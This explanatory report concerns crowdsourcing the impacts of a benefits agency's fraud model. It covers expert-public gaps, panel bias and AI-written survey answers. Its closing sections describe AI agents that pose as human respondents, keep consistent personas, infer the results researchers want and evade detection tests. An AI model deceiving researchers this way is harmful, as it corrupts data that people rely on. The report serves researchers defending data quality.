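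Part of the difference comes from who the practitioners were. Only 2.2% were Black and 40% were women, compared with 15% and 52% of the public sample, and Black people and women tended to rate the values as more important. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this underrepresentation explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely to lean liberal (52% to 26%), which explains about 27% of their different view of fairness. Most had answered a call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of developers. People who had experienced discrimination didn't rate fairness as more important than others did, although they were more likely to put it ahead of privacy.

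Crowd workers are the most relevant sample for anyone planning to use an online panel. They chose accountability less often than the public did, but otherwise chose similar values, and Jakesch and colleagues conclude that crowd workers might provide valuable input. Their ratings matched the public's less closely. With demographics held constant, crowd workers rated privacy, safety and performance about as highly as the public did, but rated accountability, fairness, transparency and autonomy lower. These gaps were small, about 3 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, but the fairness gap was as large as the one between practitioners and the public. Crowd workers also differed from the public, which was almost evenly split, on whether fairness or performance should come first when the two conflict.

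The benefits agency should take these small gaps seriously. A wrongly flagged claimant needs fair treatment and a way to appeal, and the survey's definition of accountability includes appeals. A crowd might match the public on values in general and still be slightly less concerned about fairness and accountability, which matter most here.

All 12 values came from published ethics guidelines or AI research, so nobody could add one that those sources had missed. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

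### Seeing more risk, or minding it more

People who name the same harm can still disagree about how likely it is, how serious it is, or how much weight to give it against the benefits. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, collected data that helps to separate these explanations. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". According to Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, the survey took place in early 2023, amid a surge of media coverage of AI.

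The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how ratings of risk and benefit predicted a person's overall verdict:

- Experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

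Experts gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, while the public gave it only about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues emphasise this difference, but the public was more negative because it saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did. Putting the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit into the public's equation gives a value of about 0, slightly above the experts' own −4. With the same ratings, the public would therefore have been at least as positive about AI as the experts were.

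This calculation treats risk and benefit as separate judgements, but they may not be. Someone who dislikes a technology will tend to rate it as both dangerous and useless. The correlation between risk and benefit was −0.64 in the public sample and −0.30 among the experts, so some laypeople may have based all their ratings on one general feeling. The experts were also younger (a median age of 36.5, compared with 51) and more often men (78%, compared with 48%), so some of the gap may reflect age and sex rather than expertise.

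The unequal group sizes matter less for these averages than they would for lists, since adding more people doesn't by itself raise an average. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with random subsets of 110 members of the public.

The experts weren't more optimistic than the public about everything. They thought it more likely than the public did that AI would "prefer certain groups of people". The public thought loneliness and humans losing control of AI were more likely than the experts did. An agency that consulted only laypeople might therefore hear less about discrimination than it would from experts.

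### The practitioners' survey of 2026

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares answers given in 2025 by 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners from universities and industry. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present impact on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. For the next ten years, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative impact.

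The 37-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the samples were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25 to 49 points. But they weren't random. The researchers recruited people through university email lists, social media and industry contacts. They looked for more members of the public on Reddit and on SurveySwap, where people fill in one another's surveys, and asked everyone to pass the survey on. People with strong feelings about AI are more likely to respond to invitations like these. Of the public respondents, 30% worked in technology outside AI, although their answers didn't differ significantly from the others'.

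Loakman and Lin compare their results with the Pew Research Center's 2025 report on the United States, in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive long-term impact. The corresponding figures in their own survey were 33% and 10%. Practitioners were more positive than the public in both surveys, so the direction of the difference seems reliable. The size of the difference seems unreliable, since it was 39 points in Pew's survey and 23 in Loakman and Lin's.

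Practitioners and the public largely agreed on which areas AI was helping or harming most, and their leading concern was the reliability of information. They disagreed far more about the overall balance of good and harm. When asked to pick areas where AI did more good than harm, 56% of the public chose none, compared with 21% of practitioners. The two groups seem to differ in how they weigh AI's impacts rather than in which impacts they are aware of. However, everyone chose from a list, so the survey can't show which areas they would have named unprompted.

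Self-interest may explain some of the disagreement. In favour of letting companies train models on publicly available data without explicit consent were 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners find it burdensome to get permission, and that faster development can help their pay and careers. Practitioners probably already know that writers and artists object, so crowdsourcing those objections would tell them little.

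### Which experts?

Saeri and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, did not sample the public, but it shows how much a comparison between the public and experts would depend on which experts were chosen. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

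These experts were much more alarmed than Brauner and colleagues' academics appear to have been. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. The two surveys used different questions, and AI changed a great deal between 2023 and late 2025. The surveys also drew on different kinds of experts. For the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risks, some of whom had volunteered through a public form, and they acknowledge that such people may worry more than other experts. A researcher could probably make the public look either more or less worried than experts by choosing which experts to ask.

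The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of its members came from Europe or North America and 68% were men. That limits what their ratings can show about harms that mostly affect people elsewhere. The experts also couldn't add risks to the list of 24, so a local harm that fitted none of the categories could not appear in the results.

The experts' priorities also depended on the question. When each expert picked three top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top concern and twentieth for severity. This may be because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from the full list. There was no single expert ranking to compare with a crowd's answers.

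The experts thought five risks, including environmental harm, had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even after pragmatic countermeasures. But they were given a list that included environmental harm, so the contrast with crowds that never mentioned the environment means little.

The benefits agency could adapt the Delphi method to separate naming harms from rating them. In the first round, equal numbers of claimants, other panel members and specialists would each write their own list of harms. The researchers would merge the lists and remove any sign of who wrote what. In the second round, everyone would rate every harm for likelihood and seriousness.

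If no specialist wrote about claimants with irregular earnings, but most rated the problem as serious once they saw it, they had missed it. If they rated it as minor and the claimants didn't, the groups disagree about its importance, and asking more people for ideas won't settle that. The agency could check how often the model wrongly flags such claimants, but would still have to decide how many wrongful flags are too many.

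## Who joins online panels and how respondents are selected

The delivery driver can tell the agency about his irregular earnings only if he gets through seven steps. He must have internet access, have an account on the platform, pass the prescreening, see the study before it fills up, decide that the fee is worth his time, finish the survey and have his answer kept after data cleaning. Small disadvantages at each step multiply. If people who are uneasy with technology are 20% less likely than others to get through each step, their ratio to everyone else in the dataset will be about a fifth of what it is in the population (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

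### From the population to the dataset

Some people with internet access are still not comfortable online. ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank, cites a survey of online American households with incomes of $50,000 or less, in which 36% of respondents were classified as having low digital skills. Someone who is comfortable sending voice messages may still struggle to type a paragraph into a web form.

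**Joining the platform.** Some people are more likely than others to hear about a platform, and so to join it. A TikTok video brought many new members to Prolific in 2021. In *We recently went viral on TikTok*, the company offered to credit its fees to researchers whose studies had attracted fewer than 25% men. When Tang, Birrell and Lerner used the platform the following February for *Replication* (2022), it had more than twice as many American women as men.

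Prescreening by language excludes people. Kieslich and colleagues invited only fluent English speakers, so Polish speakers with poor English could not take part, even though participants had the option of writing in Polish.

Tang and colleagues collected 800 responses on Mechanical Turk in two hours, and 800 from a gender-balanced Prolific sample in two and a half. A driver whose shift covered those hours would have missed both studies. Prolific's "representative sample" option took 49 hours to collect the same number, presumably because the last places could be filled only by people from groups with few members on the panel. It also cost $2,784, compared with $1,600 for the gender-balanced sample.

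A flat fee is worth more where wages are low, so Kieslich and colleagues had to limit places by salary band. Even so, 26 of the 119 stories they analysed came from Poland, and none came from five of the nine countries in the lowest band (Bulgaria, Croatia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia). Within a country, a fee appeals most to people with spare time and little money. That should include many benefit claimants, but a claimant may have to declare the fee as income, and the driver could reasonably decide that a few pounds aren't worth another correction to his declaration.

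Open questions take effort, and some people skip them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 Americans from an online survey marketplace, 19% skipped the question, declined to answer or had nothing to say when asked what politicians should know about respondents' own situations (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*).

When researchers clean their data, they remove answers that look careless, which can also remove sincere people who write badly. The software that Barnett and Diakopoulos used to filter comments considered length as one factor, which may have counted against people who write briefly. In Mercer's study, an automated check that included an open question flagged people with a high-school education or less 13 percentage points more often than college graduates. Some of those flagged may have lied about their education, but others probably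 just wrote poor answers.

### Random selection, quotas and weights

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pew Research Center, for example, recruits its panel by post from a random sample of home addresses and lends tablets to people without internet access. In an opt-in sample, nobody knows a given person's chance of taking part, and people who never join a panel have no chance.

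Researchers can adjust an opt-in sample by setting quotas, which fix the number of places for each group in advance, or by weighting the answers afterwards, so that some count for more than others. For example, if people over 65 make up 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts double. Both methods assume that the people who took part resemble those in their group who did not.

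Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* used three opt-in samples and three probability panels to survey 29,937 Americans in the summer of 2021. The researchers compared the results with 28 known figures, mostly from government surveys. The opt-in samples had quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education, and the researchers weighted all six samples in the same way. The opt-in results were still wrong by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the probability panels. For adults under 30 and Hispanic adults, the average opt-in error was about 11 points.

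Enns and Marshall (2026) reply in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that respondents in probability samples now select themselves too. Only about 2–3% of people invited to the most rigorous American surveys take part. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a firm that sells both probability and opt-in samples. They also object that Pew tested just three opt-in samples, all with simple quotas, and that two of them drew on marketplaces that pool respondents from many sources.

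The 5.8-point figure doesn't apply to every opt-in survey, and we can infer little from it about Prolific because Pew didn't name the suppliers it tested. A low response rate means that a probability sample could be badly biased, but the three probability panels Pew tested were not on most of its 28 measures. The exception was voter turnout, which all three overestimated by 8 or 9 points. People who care about civic life seem more willing to join a survey panel, even when the invitation is random.

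### A sample that matches and still differs

Suppose the agency recruits 200 people who match the population exactly on age, sex and ethnicity. In the table below, "uneasy" means uncomfortable with technology, which nobody measured. The numbers are invented, and both age bands have the correct proportions of each sex and ethnic group.

| Age | Population, per 200 people | Uneasy | Sample | Uneasy |
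|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 50 and over | 100 | 50 | 100 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 70 (35%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |

The sample passes every demographic check but includes less than a third of the uneasy people it should. Weighting by age, sex and ethnicity doesn't correct this, because those proportions are already right.

Weighting can even make an estimate worse. Enns and Marshall imagine a political survey in which few people with little education take part, and those who do are unusually interested in politics. Giving their answers more weight makes the public look more interested in politics than it is. Older panel members could distort a study of AI in the same way, since a 75-year-old who takes paid surveys online is probably better with computers than most people of that age.

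Prolific's representative option matches a sample to the population on age, sex and ethnicity. According to Prolific, researchers can replace ethnicity with political affiliation or, in Britain, with region. The standard version has five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic categories, which makes 50 combinations. It requires at least 300 participants, so a small combination may have only one participant. It doesn't match on education or socio-economic status, though the company plans to add them. It is available only for the United States and the United Kingdom, so Amsterdam could not have used it.

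The categories are also coarse. The oldest age band is 55 and over, which people in their late fifties could fill on their own. In Tang and colleagues' representative sample, 12% were 65 or older, compared with 20% in Pew's weighted data. Prolific has since revised its age bands. The ethnic categories are White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other, with no separate category for Hispanic people. In Britain, a quota for Asian respondents could be filled without anyone of Bangladeshi descent. None of the categories records whether someone is a migrant, which mattered most in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal.

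Prolific's sex filter uses the sex recorded on a person's official documents and offers only male and female. Kieslich and colleagues therefore asked about gender separately, and three of the 119 people whose stories they analysed were non-binary. Asking separately made the sample easier to describe but did not bring in more non-binary people.

### How panel members differ from the public

The best-documented difference is experience with technology. Hargittai and Shaw (2020), in *Comparing Internet Experiences and Prosociality*, found that Mechanical Turk workers had better internet skills than a national sample from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The first three rows of the table come from a companion paper on the same surveys, Shaw and Hargittai's *Do the Online Activities of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* (2021). The fourth comes from Tang and colleagues,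 and the last two come from *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, which compares 1,510 Americans on Prolific with 1,099 recruited by the research company Ipsos. Both Prolific samples used the representative option.

| Measure and year | Online platform | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average age, 2016 | Mechanical Turk 34 | NORC 49 |
| Internet skills from 1 to 5, 2016 | Mechanical Turk 4.0 | NORC 3.4 |
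| Visits Reddit, 2016 | Mechanical Turk 73% | NORC 12% |
| High-school education or less, 2022 | Mechanical Turk 8%, Prolific 13% | Pew (2019) 38% |
| Did not finish high school, 2024 | Prolific 0.7% | Ipsos 10.4% |
| No experience with AI or robots, 2024 | Prolific 16% | Ipsos 48% |

The NORC respondents also answered online, so the gap in skills between Mechanical Turk workers and the whole population was probably larger.

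These differences matter more for some questions than for others. Tang and colleagues asked 30 questions about privacy and security that Pew had put to its probability panel in 2019. They measured the gap between two samples as the share of people who would have to change their answers to make the samples match. For Prolific's representative sample, the gap was 5% on questions about perceptions, such as whether people trust companies with their data, and 23% on factual questions. For Mechanical Turk, the gap was 30% on both. Prolific respondents knew more than the public, while Mechanical Turk workers were wrong more often than the public. The Pew data were more than two years older, which may explain some of the gaps.

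People draw on both opinion and knowledge when they name an AI system's impacts. Prolific members may be good at spotting a data leak but less likely to foresee how a form could confuse someone who has never heard of web cookies.

Tang and colleagues' reassuring result about perceptions may not extend to AI. In the comparison with Ipsos, answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and Prolific respondents saw less risk in AI. For example, 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI didn't reliably explain the gaps, so weighting by those characteristics wouldn't remove them. Ipsos had also used quotas and commercial panels, so the study is good evidence that the choice of panel changes the results but weaker evidence of what the public thinks.

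### When people misdescribe themselves

The accuracy of a sub-sample depends on members' profile answers. Prolific checks its members' identity documents, but these don't show whether someone writes advertising copy or claims housing benefit. Answers also go out of date. If the driver filled in his profile in January and first claimed benefits in March, a search for claimants will miss him, and it may include someone who stopped claiming years ago.

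Some people lie about themselves to qualify for more studies, and they have more reason to lie when a study pays well and they can guess whom the researchers want. In 2022, Pew Research Center asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of those under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, though the true share rounds to zero. Some may have claimed to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions. Others may answer yes to everything, including whether they are Hispanic.

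False answers are especially damaging when the group being studied is small. In Mercer's survey, 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. Suppose 3% of a panel receive a certain benefit and 9% of the rest falsely say they do. About three quarters of the people who said they received the benefit would be answering falsely. Even if only 1% of the rest gave false answers, the share would be about a quarter.

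The same problem can make a rare opinion look common. An opt-in poll in December 2023 reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its probability panel the same question a month later, 3% agreed.

Mercer tested three ways to remove such respondents. Four trap questions, including one about visiting the International Space Station, flagged 18% of the sample, and the automated check flagged nearly half. Removing the people either method flagged reduced the number of implausible answers. The third method, which kept only people whose names and addresses matched a database of voters, made the data slightly worse. Half the sample refused to give their details, and those who refused were more honest on average. Only 3% of them answered yes to ten or more of 15 yes/no questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

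A benefits agency should also be wary of asking for proof, because genuine claimants have good cause not to identify themselves to the body that investigates them. It would do better to repeat the screening question within the survey, among several others, so that respondents cannot tell which answer matters. It could then ask for a detail that claimants would know, such as how they last reported a change in their earnings.

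A sample can match one known figure and still be biased. Before any screening, Mercer's respondents split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, close to the result of the 2024 election. Removing those who failed the trap questions gave Harris a three-point lead. False respondents had disproportionately said they voted for Trump, perhaps because he won, and this had hidden an excess of Harris voters among the genuine respondents.

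### Carelessness on different platforms

Mercer's respondents came from a marketplace, and their behaviour is a poor guide to how Prolific's respondents behave. Tang and colleagues asked people to define "digital privacy" in their own words. On Mechanical Turk, 39% gave irrelevant, nonsensical or copied answers, compared with fewer than 1% on Prolific, although the researchers had admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with high approval ratings. Barnett and Diakopoulos collected comments on Mechanical Turk until the month before Tang's survey and discarded a share similar to Tang's 39%.

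*Data quality in online human-subjects research* also reports that people on Prolific and CloudResearch passed attention checks and gave meaningful answers more often than those on Mechanical Turk or Qualtrics. A 2026 comparison of ten platforms found that Mechanical Turk was the outlier for answers that seemed to come from chatbots, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific's own research team ran that comparison, but earlier studies also found lower-quality data on Mechanical Turk.

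Careless respondents are mostly people rather than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes surveys between 2018 and 2023 of Mechanical Turk workers who had a record of poor answers and were probably human. In an impact study, an open question is the main source of data and also a useful check on response quality. Tang and colleagues found that an open question improved their Mechanical Turk data, but a multiple-choice attention check did not. They advise against adding checks on Prolific, where the checks lengthened the survey without making the results more accurate.

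### Does discovery need a representative sample?

Researchers who only want to discover impacts don't need a representative sample to check a harm that somebody has already described. The agency can check the driver's point however unusual the other respondents are, and whether or not he is really a driver. A panel with more experience of AI than the public may also be better at imagining how a model could fail.

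The reply doesn't apply to figures for how common a concern is or how groups differ, and it fails when the panel leaves out the people who would know about a harm. This is a particular risk with digital public services, because someone who can't complete an online declaration is unlikely to take online surveys for money.

If 200 respondents are chosen at random, there is an 87% chance that at least one will raise a harm that one person in a hundred would think of. Suppose everyone who would think of it is uneasy with technology, and the seven steps make such people a fifth as common among respondents. The chance then falls to about 35%, and the agency would need roughly 950 respondents to bring it back to 87%.

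It would be cheaper to look for these people elsewhere, for instance by interviewing claimants in a welfare office, with an interpreter where necessary. If one in ten people who seek help with their forms there would mention the harm, 20 interviews would give an 88% chance of hearing about it.

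## Answers written by AI, and AI used in place of respondents

Unlike an interviewer in a welfare office, an agency that collects typed answers from an online panel can't see who is answering, and any panel member can ask a chatbot to write for them. Some researchers also use language models openly, to add to a crowd's answers or to replace the crowd.

### Four ways a model gets into the data

The table shows what each kind of AI use would mean for the benefits agency and its 200 responses.

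| What happens | Where the idea comes from | What the agency loses |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery driver asks a chatbot to tidy up his answer | the driver | his own wording, and perhaps the detail that mattered |
| A panel member pastes in a chatbot's answer | the model | one person's knowledge |
| An AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, takes the whole survey | the model | the person, and any truth in the answers about age or income |
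| The agency's staff ask a model to answer | the model | nothing, if they label the answers and still ask people |

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, call the first two "partial mediation" and the third "full delegation", and note that there is no sharp line between them. They also describe "spillover", when people behave differently because they expect AI to be present. For example, a panel member who knows that researchers look for chatbot text might avoid phrases that sound like it.

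Researchers usually can't tell whether a respondent used a chatbot to tidy his own answer or pasted in one it wrote, and the difference matters. Suppose the driver types that his money changes every week, that he is always fixing the form and that the computer will think he is lying. A chatbot might turn this into a sentence about "individuals with non-standard employment patterns". The idea is still his, but a caseworker who reads the new version won't know to look at people who often correct their declarations. Another panel member could get the same sentence from the chatbot without having had an irregular income.

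### Why open questions are the most exposed

Questions about impacts are tempting to answer with a chatbot because they take a person several minutes of thought, the page already contains the description a chatbot needs, and there are no wrong answers that would expose its use. Rules meant to improve the writing, such as the minimum length and the bonus in Kieslich and colleagues' news study, add to the temptation. The researchers blocked pasting but still removed 17 stories for suspected AI use.

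People seem to use AI mainly for open questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. Only 67% of these participants passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91% of the others, although the leading chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin attribute the gap to people getting help with the open questions and clicking through the rest without reading. An impact study depends almost entirely on its open questions, so even a modest rate of AI use across a whole survey could seriously damage its results.

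### How model text narrows the list

Xu and Malkin also asked how drone operators should handle people's data. The suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the other answers. Yet the suspected answers were more like one another in both wording and meaning.

An AI answer can look more thorough than a human one and still add fewer new harms to the list. If 50 people each describe one harm from their own lives, the list could contain 50 harms. If 50 chatbot answers each name four harms from the same set of ten, the list can contain at most ten. A researcher who judged answers by how many harms each one named, or paid a bonus for thoroughness, would prefer the chatbot answers.

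The same narrowing appeared in answers to an attention-check question, which asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist, and Alan Turing appeared in six answers. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist, and they most often chose someone from their own lives, such as a relative who had died.

The evidence on similarity has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific, so comparing AI and human answers is nearly the same as comparing the two platforms. Also, 20 of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants in the main version of the survey had closely related internet addresses. If a few people each submitted several responses, those would resemble one another even if nobody used AI.

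Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, avoid this problem by comparing human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers they generated using language models. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly on sensitive questions about social groups. But the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and a participant who first tells the chatbot about their own experience should get a less generic answer.

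The positive tone of AI-written answers is a particular problem for a study of harms. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the project began when a colleague of Janet Xu's noticed survey answers that didn't seem human. They were long and suspiciously nice, with few typos. Xu said "there's usually some amount of snark" in what people write. Claimants who feel an agency has treated them badly have reason to be rude about its new fraud model, and their complaints may be the most useful answers the agency gets.

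Mercer published seven apparently AI-written answers to the survey's question about what politicians should know. Six mention health or healthcare, and most are about the cost of living. Many people share these concerns, but a politician would learn nothing from the answers about any one person's situation. Mercer used the examples to explain a category, so they may be more alike than the full set.

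### How many people use AI for their answers

Estimates of AI use in open answers range from 1% to 84%, mainly because researchers measure different things on different platforms.

| Source | Platform | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | online marketplace, 2024 | answers that read like AI | 1% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | a popular research platform | people who reported using AI for open answers | 34% |
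| Rilla, Werner and colleagues, pilot | Prolific | people who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open question | 45% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | suspicious copying and pasting, or an admission | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | the same | 84% |

Mercer's 1% is a minimum because it includes only answers in a recognisable AI style. The software that sorted the answers was also never properly tested on this category, which the team added after people had coded the answers used for checking.

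*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, a 2025 preprint by Rilla, Werner and colleagues, described up to 45% of submissions as evidently shaped by AI. That figure is closer to a maximum, because people also copy text for other reasons, such as looking up a word or saving a draft. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but the researchers suspected only 23% of using AI. The published version of the preprint is more cautious and mentions only "potential cases".

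The 34% figure counts people rather than answers, so it may include people who used a chatbot for one hard question and answered the others alone. It also relies on people reporting their AI use honestly. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI, although five copied and pasted in ways that looked suspicious.

For the benefits agency, the main problem is that it gets fewer human answers. Suppose a chatbot writes 8% of the 200 answers and never mentions an impact that one person in a hundred would think of. That leaves 184 human answers, and the chance of hearing about the impact falls from 87% to 84%. If the chatbot writes 34% of the answers, the chance falls to 73%, and if it writes 84%, to 28%. This assumes that chatbot users are as likely as anyone else to know about the impact. They may be more likely to, since people who find writing difficult have the most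 reason to ask for help, and a harm caused by confusing forms would affect many of the same people.

### Blocking paste and asking people not to use AI

Xu and Malkin tested two simple ways to reduce AI use, as well as a longer survey that might have increased it. The table shows all five versions.

| Version | Platform | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
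| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 84% |
| Five minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27%, by a different measure |

Suspected AI use fell from four people to none when researchers asked people not to use it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The request is still worth making because it takes almost no effort, though it won't stop everyone. Rilla, Werner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Veniamin Veselovsky and co-authors in which up to 24% of crowd workers used AI after being asked not to.

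Blocking copy and paste had disappointing results. Detected AI use fell from 84% to 27%, but that may overstate the effect, because pasting was the main sign of AI use in the other versions, and the researchers had to judge this one from the answers and other traces. Also, 29% of the participants gave answers that were useless for other reasons, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. Blocking paste evidently didn't make people who wanted to finish quickly think more about their answers. Xu and Malkin advise against it for now, though they suspect it would work better on other platforms.

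In a pilot by Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted. For the main study, on Prolific, the team blocked both actions and added several tests for bots. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste. The team changed several things at once, so the block may not explain the whole drop. Some participants passed every test but still gave identical nonsensical answers.

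A block on pasting also affects people who paste for good reasons. A claimant with poor English might write in Bengali and paste in a translation. Removing every pasted answer to protect data quality would exclude that person, and online panels already have too few people like them.

### What AI agents can do

The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that takes surveys without human help once someone has started it. It keeps up a consistent character, remembers its earlier answers and can infer which result a researcher hopes for. Westwood concluded in 2025 that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response", according to the abstract reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that none of the detection methods he tried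 identified the agent.

Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few were needed because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,000 people with a two-point lead, 21 extra answers for the trailing candidate would reverse the result. The same number of fake answers could badly distort an estimate of how many claimants are worried, but would do less harm to a list of possible impacts, because the agency can check each impact regardless of who suggested it.

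Later tests confirm that agents can complete surveys but also show that they are easier to catch than Westwood's result suggests. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026), small models that anyone can download passed every attention check in a test survey. In September 2026, *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues) compared nine agents, each of which took a survey 40 times, with 3,242 people on Prolific. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine.

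Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues found that the agents differed most from people in their open text. This is encouraging for impact studies, which collect a lot of it, but comparing the average agent answer with the average human answer doesn't show that a researcher could pick out one agent among 200 respondents. They also represented text as a long list of numbers, and measured distances tend to grow with the length of the list, so the larger difference for text than for simpler measures such as response time may be partly an artefact. Their respondents mostly wrote words or short phrases they associated with AI, which are very different from a paragraph about what could go wrong with a fraud model.

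In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt their survey 270 times, and the agents completed it 63 times. Google's Gemini refused every time. When the survey asked for answers from real people, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 attempts. The agents disclosed that they were AI in all but two of the 63 completed surveys. Disclosure was much rarer in the September study, where the agents played human characters and only one of the nine regularly disclosed AI use. A question about AI use therefore detects agents that have not been told to pose as human.

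### How often agents take surveys

The best measurements of how common agents are come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published in October. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person to learn how often real people fail. Some tests caught hardly any agents, and others wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people. The researchers kept five tests that few people but many commercial agents failed, and counted anyone who failed at least one as possible AI.

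| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| CintTheorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Twelve participants failed on Prolific, about seven more than expected if all were human and behaved like the people tested in person, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may also behave differently at home than with a research assistant in the room. Someone who pasted an answer from a website could fail without using an agent, so the higher figures probably include both agents and people who took shortcuts.

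*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a Prolific-led comparison of ten platforms, tried to count only AI agents. Among 5,200 respondents, its main test flagged between 11% and 16% of those on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform. Even the answers flagged on Mechanical Turk looked more like the work of older, scripted bots than of AI agents. Three chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, while the flagged respondents did badly.

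Retraction Watch reports that, before the study, the test had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. With samples of that size, the true error rates could still be about 2%. Westwood raises the more serious objection that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the test.

Critics raise the same objection to Westwood's work. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that he withheld the code for his agent, so nobody else can check how well it evades detection. They also argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform such as Prolific, which checks identities and compares a member's behaviour across many studies. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply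 in May 2026, and the authors posted it themselves. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction between completing a survey and keeping an account is sound, because showing that an agent can pass a survey's checks does not show how many agents have accounts.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues provide some independent support for the critics. They expanded Westwood's instructions and gave them to three commercial agents. Their tests caught every run in which the agent worked alone. When a person helped, two of the three agents sometimes escaped detection, and ChatGPT Atlas escaped in a third of its runs. The tests also caught every agent that six experts had built without seeing the survey. An agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run and earned a $1 fee.

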